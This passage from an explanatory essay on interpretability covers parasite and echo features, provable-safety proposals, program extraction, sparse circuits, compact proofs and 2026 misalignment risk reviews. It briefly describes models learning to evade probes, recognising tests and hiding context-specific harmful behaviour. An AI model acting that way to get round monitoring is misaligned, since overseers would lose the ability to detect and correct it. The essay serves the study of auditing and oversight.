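A third possibility is to penalize complex maps. Some evidence supports this, since simpler maps became sufficient as the largest Pythia model learned the task. But researchers had the same problem with probes, where a powerful probe can learn the answers itself, and they never agreed on how much accuracy would justify a more complex probe. A practical alternative is to try the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it works equally well there, its success is no evidence about what the trained network has learned.

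### Parasite features

Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They found a map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model Pythia-1b preferred a singular or plural verb. The map only rotated the model's vectors and then applied a linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers.

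This was possible because the vectors have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. The map connects these directions although the model doesn't, and the researchers call the result a parasite feature. The two-unit network raised the same suspicion, since the map used a unit that nothing else in the network reads to compute the value it wrote into the unit that determines the answer.

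A false match is more dangerous when the rule is plausible, which the gender rule isn't. The researchers' other example is carrying the 1 in addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that controlled the answers well.

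Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions that the map used. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, close to the 99.1 percent average after deleting random directions. So the model hardly needed the two directions to calculate the answer, even though they could control it. This is strong evidence against that carry variable, but not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion. The model could also have a carry variable in a nonlinear form.

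The position of ordinary inputs is another clue. For genuine subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. For the two parasite features, both kinds of input lay in a neutral region, where moving them slightly did not change the output, and only the swap moved them out of that region.

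### Several explanations that all pass

Genuine features can also support more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to allow a complete search of the candidates. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are different ways to compute this, for example:

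- A or B is true, but A and B are not both true.
- A is true without B, or B is true without A.

The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate values can differ. When both inputs are true, the first method's intermediate conditions, "A or B" and "A and B", are both true, while the second method's are both false.

The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR on the network, and each passed every swap in several different places. They also started from the network, looking for parts that computed XOR on their own. They found many, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that matching effects under intervention do not by themselves show where the network represents each variable.

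Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One could require only that it predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. That seems reasonable for an audit if the rival explanations agree on every input that matters. Rival explanations of the XOR network must agree, because there are only four inputs. But two descriptions of the bank's model could agree on every request tested so far and differ on one that combines a typed account number with instructions from an email. An auditor who has two such descriptions should look for a request on which they disagree and test the model on it.

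It is hard to know how serious the problem is for large models, where nobody can check every candidate. A large model has more places to find a match, but an algorithm with many variables also has to pass more swaps.

### Duplicate features and missing relations

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without requiring anyone to propose an algorithm first. Wattenberg and Viégas warned in 2024 that such a list could contain the same concept several times and leave out relations altogether. They considered a network that represents an ordered pair by the formula

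r = Ax + By

where x and y are the vectors for the two items, and the matrices A and B transform them according to their place in the pair.

For example, let Ann be (1, 0, 0, 0) and Bill be (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose A leaves a vector unchanged and B moves its first two numbers to the last two places. Then "Ann loves Bill" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Bill loves Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two sentences have different vectors. But an autoencoder trained on many such pairs would probably learn two separate features for Ann, (1, 0, 0, 0) as the lover and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the loved. These features are at right angles, so we can't tell from the vectors alone that they stand for the same person.

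Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. Representing pairs produces two echoes of each concept, and representing lists of three produces three. If a network binds pairs of features with compressed outer products, 1,000 features could produce up to a million combinations. There are signs of something similar in practice. One language model's feature dictionary has separate entries for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

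Echoes could mislead anyone who uses a feature to control a model. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's vector. A probe for toxic language might detect only the echo of the previous word's toxicity. Subtracting that echo would leave the current word's toxicity in place, which might have more influence on what the model writes next. Similarly, a bank that disabled one feature for "account mentioned in an email" might leave behind an echo that still affects payments.

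The list could also miss relational information. The matching tags that connect people to countries may be effectively random, which would give an autoencoder no regular pattern to learn. An autoencoder could also miss rare combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for it to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. The combination of a familiar landlord and an unfamiliar account may be just as rare, and an auditor would particularly want to find it.

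Later work suggests that researchers can sometimes regroup duplicate features. Zhang and McCoy grouped them by word and role, and Lee and colleagues grouped them by square and colour in OthelloGPT. Lee and colleagues also built a version of their probe that split each square into a row and a column. With either version, they could change several squares at once, and the model's predicted moves had almost no errors. But their control with random vectors showed that successful regrouping doesn't prove there are shared parts.

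Researchers have made less progress on missing relations. GPT-OSS spreads information about structure over several tokens' vectors, so a list of the features in any one vector could miss much of it.

### What an auditor should test

Suppose an auditor's description of the bank's model has a variable N, which is true if the customer named the account, and a map that locates N in the model's vectors. The research on causal abstraction suggests these tests, though applying them to an audit is an inference:

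| Test | What a good result helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Swap N between requests for which rival rules predict different payments | N is present but unused, or one of those rivals is correct |
| Fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, and check that it does much worse | The map does the work itself |
| Fit the same kind of map to an absurd rule, such as paying only customers whose names start with a vowel, and check that it does much worse | The map can connect unrelated directions at will |
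| Keep the map fixed and try new names, currencies and wordings | The map has memorised its examples |
| Delete the directions that hold N, and check that the model makes more mistakes about named accounts | N is a parasite feature |
| Check the value of N when the model pays the wrong account | The description explains only correct payments |

The comparison with an absurd rule will rarely give a clear pass or fail. Even rotations had some effect on verbs in the experiment with gender, so the auditor should treat the absurd rule's score as a baseline that N must beat by a wide margin. The deletion test can instead miss a variable that the model normally uses, because back-up components may keep the model working without it.

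The check on wrong payments comes from the philosophy of representation. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the representation can be wrong. If the model pays an account that nobody named, N might be true when it should have been false, in which case the description explains the mistake. If N is correctly false and the model pays anyway, something outside the description caused the payment, and the auditor has found part of the residual.

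## What a symbolic audit could guarantee

The tests just described can show that a description of a network is false, but passing any number of them doesn't prove that the network will always behave well. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose translating what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and proving that the code is safe.

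### The proposal for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover how to do a task, for example by training a neural network.
2. Write a formal specification of what the software must and must not do.
3. Produce code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that it does.

People would keep control of the specification, and AI systems would do most of the remaining work. Nobody would have to trust the system that found a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of Python.

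Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy inside to verify, so they propose that a second AI system study the trained network and translate it into ordinary code, which people would generally run instead. They argue that little would be lost. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights a little at a time, which nobody can do with the text of a program. After training, however, a network only executes what it has learned, and ordinary code might do that just as efficiently.

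If a bank replaces the network with the extracted code, a proof about the code covers everything the software does, but the software loses any ability the translation missed. If the bank keeps running the network, the proof covers only the translation, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any behavior the translation missed.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that relying on anything less than proof is unsafe. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. They infer that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right in principle for a machine with finitely many states. But the shortest proof might require checking every input, which is infeasible even for twenty-word sentences. A system could therefore be safe even if no one could ever write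 down the proof.

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, which leaves specification and translation as the harder steps. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials. Researchers have tried several approaches to translation.

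### Programs extracted from networks

In 2024, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and others published MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. It first replaces a network's continuous activity with a finite set of states, then searches for simple formulas that describe how the network moves between them. MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks directly, solved 30, including some that MIPS did not.

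Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen took a different approach in 2023 with Transformer Programs. They restricted a transformer during training, for example by allowing only all-or-nothing attention, so that they could convert it directly into a program afterwards. This makes the translation exact, but the method only works for networks trained this way.

The programs resemble RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's parts can do. Researchers could already compile RASP programs into transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method for decompiling unrestricted transformers into programs. The method often produces a short, readable program that implements the same algorithm as the network. The networks were small versions of GPT-2 trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.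 The evidence concerns those that could also handle inputs longer than any in their training data.

This should encourage implementationalists, because the networks that generalised well contained something like a program. But formal languages have exact rules, and eliminativists would expect much less success on ordinary text.

Extraction works best when a network was written to follow a plan. AI agents can now write a small network's weights directly, without training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network that OpenAI's model Astra wrote to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Two agents independently translated this network into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both showed that the network ignores the bricks.

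Two models could do this even without knowing that the network played a game. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced about 46,000 tokens of output and Astra about 21,000, which is modest for such models. The agents also translated badly written networks, including their flaws. This is ideal for an audit, because the translation shows what the network does rather than what its designer intended. However, the researchers attribute the success to the explicit plan in these networks, which they contrast with the distributed representations that training produces.

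### Networks trained to be readable

Training can also produce networks that are easier to read without forcing them to be programs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units.

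The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

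The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the text should end.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it uses an average, although the obvious symbolic description would be that it counts the open brackets. One attention head calculates roughly what share of the tokens so far are open brackets, and another checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. A nested list with two open brackets among its first 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a simple list of the same length. If the nested list continues to 100 tokens with no more open brackets, its average falls to 0.02, and we would expect the model to wrongly close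 it with one bracket.

The model did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also got it to close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment earlier in the program. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

This supports limitivism, because the model approximates a counting rule and a numerical account of its mechanism predicts where the rule fails. An auditor who had only the rule "count the brackets" would have had no reason to test long lists.

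Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. The researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

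To learn about dense models anyway, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on where Python code needs a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so these results are early.

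*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have explanations of their own, and that this isn't true of dense models. But one weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, so an explanation that is right for one kind of input may be incomplete for another.

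### Proofs about the network itself

An auditor who can't replace a network with code could still try to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 weights. These transformers are much larger than the recurrent networks MIPS translated, but GPT-OSS is more than two million times larger still.

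The transformers find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, for example, 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 40 gets most of the rest.

With four numbers there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a transformer on all of them. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that used their understanding of the mechanism. They showed, for example, that the transformer must get the input 5, 9, 41, 12 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs end in 12, have 41 as their largest number, and otherwise contain only 5s or only 9s. There are far fewer inputs of this simpler kind, and each one covers many others.

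Further shortcuts treat parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover as if they always did as much harm as possible. The resulting guarantees are valid but weaker. The averages for 151 transformers were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
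| The same, but with a cruder way of adding worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third saves comparatively little further computation and lowers the guarantee far more. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for transformers that matched the explanation more closely.

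Such a proof has an advantage over the tests in the previous section, which several rival descriptions can pass. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false, because the proof allows for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. An auditor would therefore not need to know which of two rival descriptions is correct if either gave a good enough guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the strength of the proof and the computation it requires as a way to grade explanations.

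The main obstacle is noise, the error introduced by simplifying the model's matrices. The transformer's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and a simplified version of the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one at a time and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. This happened within one layer, and a language model has dozens. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to estimate what typically happens instead, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

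### What a residual does to a guarantee

The same problem affects any description with several steps. Suppose a description of the bank's model has ten steps, and each holds for 90.3 percent of requests. (This number is only an illustration. It is the average success rate of the edits to GPT-OSS, which measures something different.) If the errors are independent, all ten steps hold for 0.903¹⁰, or about 36 percent, of requests. For all ten to hold for 99 percent, each step would have to hold for about 99.9 percent.

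Errors may not be independent. The whole description holds for 90.3 percent of requests if all the steps fail on the same ones, but for only 3 percent if no two steps fail on the same request, because the failures then add up to 97 percent. An auditor who doesn't know how the errors are related can guarantee only the 3 percent, and an eleventh step would reduce that guarantee to zero. The proofs in the table are weak for this reason.

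Testing the whole model avoids multiplying the errors of its parts, but it takes many tests to show that failures are rare. Suppose the bank tests 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no mistakes. If the model's true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The bank can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. At a million transfers a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 mistakes a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure.

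Rare behaviour is especially likely to end up in the residual. Researchers usually fit a description by reducing its average error, and a kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 hardly affects the average. The description could be wrong about every such request and still be right about 99.999 percent of all requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests has only about a 3 percent chance of including one, but a bank that receives a million requests a day would get about ten. A fraudster who discovered the weakness could send many more, and an error rate estimated from random tests would no longer apply.

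Proofs about average accuracy have a similar weakness. A guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs to the number-comparing transformer unverified. Gross and colleagues note that their approach works for any formally specified measure of performance, so an auditor could try to bound the rate of one serious error instead. But the auditor would then need to define that error for every possible request, and "an account the customer named" is much harder to define than "the largest number".

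### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards descriptions complete enough for a guarantee. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, thinks they should. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares the alternatives to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if people understand why it works.

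Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the most demanding tests of an explanation, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Gao sees this as a way to measure progress and suggests aiming for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), its leader, Neel Nanda, explains that the team now works directly on safety problems and judges its progress by measurable tasks that stand in for them. He recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the hope of fully understanding a model had not worked out and that he saw no realistic prospect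 of the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

A comment on Gao's essay gives a good reason for this doubt. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. That requires knowing about the whole model, which has far too much detail for anyone to grasp. Back-up components make this problem practical as well as theoretical.

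The pragmatic approach also has problems. Another comment points out that if developers use a signal from inside a model to improve its behaviour, they may reward the model for hiding what the signal detects. For example, if the bank retrained its model whenever a probe reported a suspicious payment, the model might learn to make such payments without triggering the probe. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on each task, researchers will keep whatever scores well, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model.

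Both sides are partly right, because they have different goals. Only something like Gao's goal could support a guarantee about a network, but Nanda's pessimism fits the results so far. Researchers have proved useful bounds for networks with thousands of weights and found readable circuits in models with tens of millions, but the models that most need auditing have many billions. AI systems might do much of the work in future, as they did with the Breakout networks, but they can't find a short explanation if none exists. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

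### What partial audits can do

An auditor can show that a model is unsafe without describing it completely. The circuit for brackets covered a tiny part of one model's behaviour, but the researchers used it to find inputs on which the model failed. They could confirm the failure by running the model, whether or not their description was complete. This kind of audit can find faults and suggest where to test, but finding no faults would not show that the model has none.

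An audit might also be complete for a narrow domain. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether a network could have a good explanation for each small region of its inputs but no single explanation for all of them. If so, the bank could try to verify its model on simple payment requests and send everything else to a person. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest building a readable sparse model that matches a dense one only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. They think this could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

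The bank can get a much stronger guarantee by checking the payments instead of the model. Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring an AI system to prove that each action it recommends is safe before the action takes place, even if nobody understands the system. At the bank, a short conventional program could block any payment unless the account number appears in the customer's own message or on a list the customer has approved. Programmers can verify such a program with existing methods, and the guarantee would hold whatever the model did internally.

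The hard part is then writing the specification. The program would block "pay my landlord, same as last month" unless the landlord was already on the list. It would also allow a payment to an account number that a customer had copied from a fraudulent email. Many harms are harder to define than a payment to the wrong account. For example, no short program can check whether a model's advice is honest, so people still want to know what happens inside models.

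### Assurance in 2026

The safety arguments that AI companies make are far from proofs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers didn't intend, which is called misalignment. It argues, among other things, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The evidence includes experience with earlier models, an assessment of the current ones, and monitoring of how staff use them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

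The limitations Anthropic lists seem to describe a residual. Models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Some harmful behaviour might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Either would undermine the calculation from 3,000 clean tests, because the tests would not be a fair sample of what the model does in use.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a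 higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm gets weaker as models become more capable. A symbolic audit could in principle replace that argument with evidence about how a model makes decisions. None of the methods described here can yet provide that evidence for a model of this size.

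METR's conclusions also depended on what Anthropic let it see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. METR had much more access for two publications in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI systems speeding up AI research was low in mid-July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

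Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anyone can check a formal proof, but checking a proof about a network normally requires the network's weights, which companies like Anthropic also keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might eventually help. Tegmark and Omohundro mention them as a way to protect privacy. But a company would first need a proof about its model. The longest step in producing one is currently finding a description of the model from which anyone could prove something useful.
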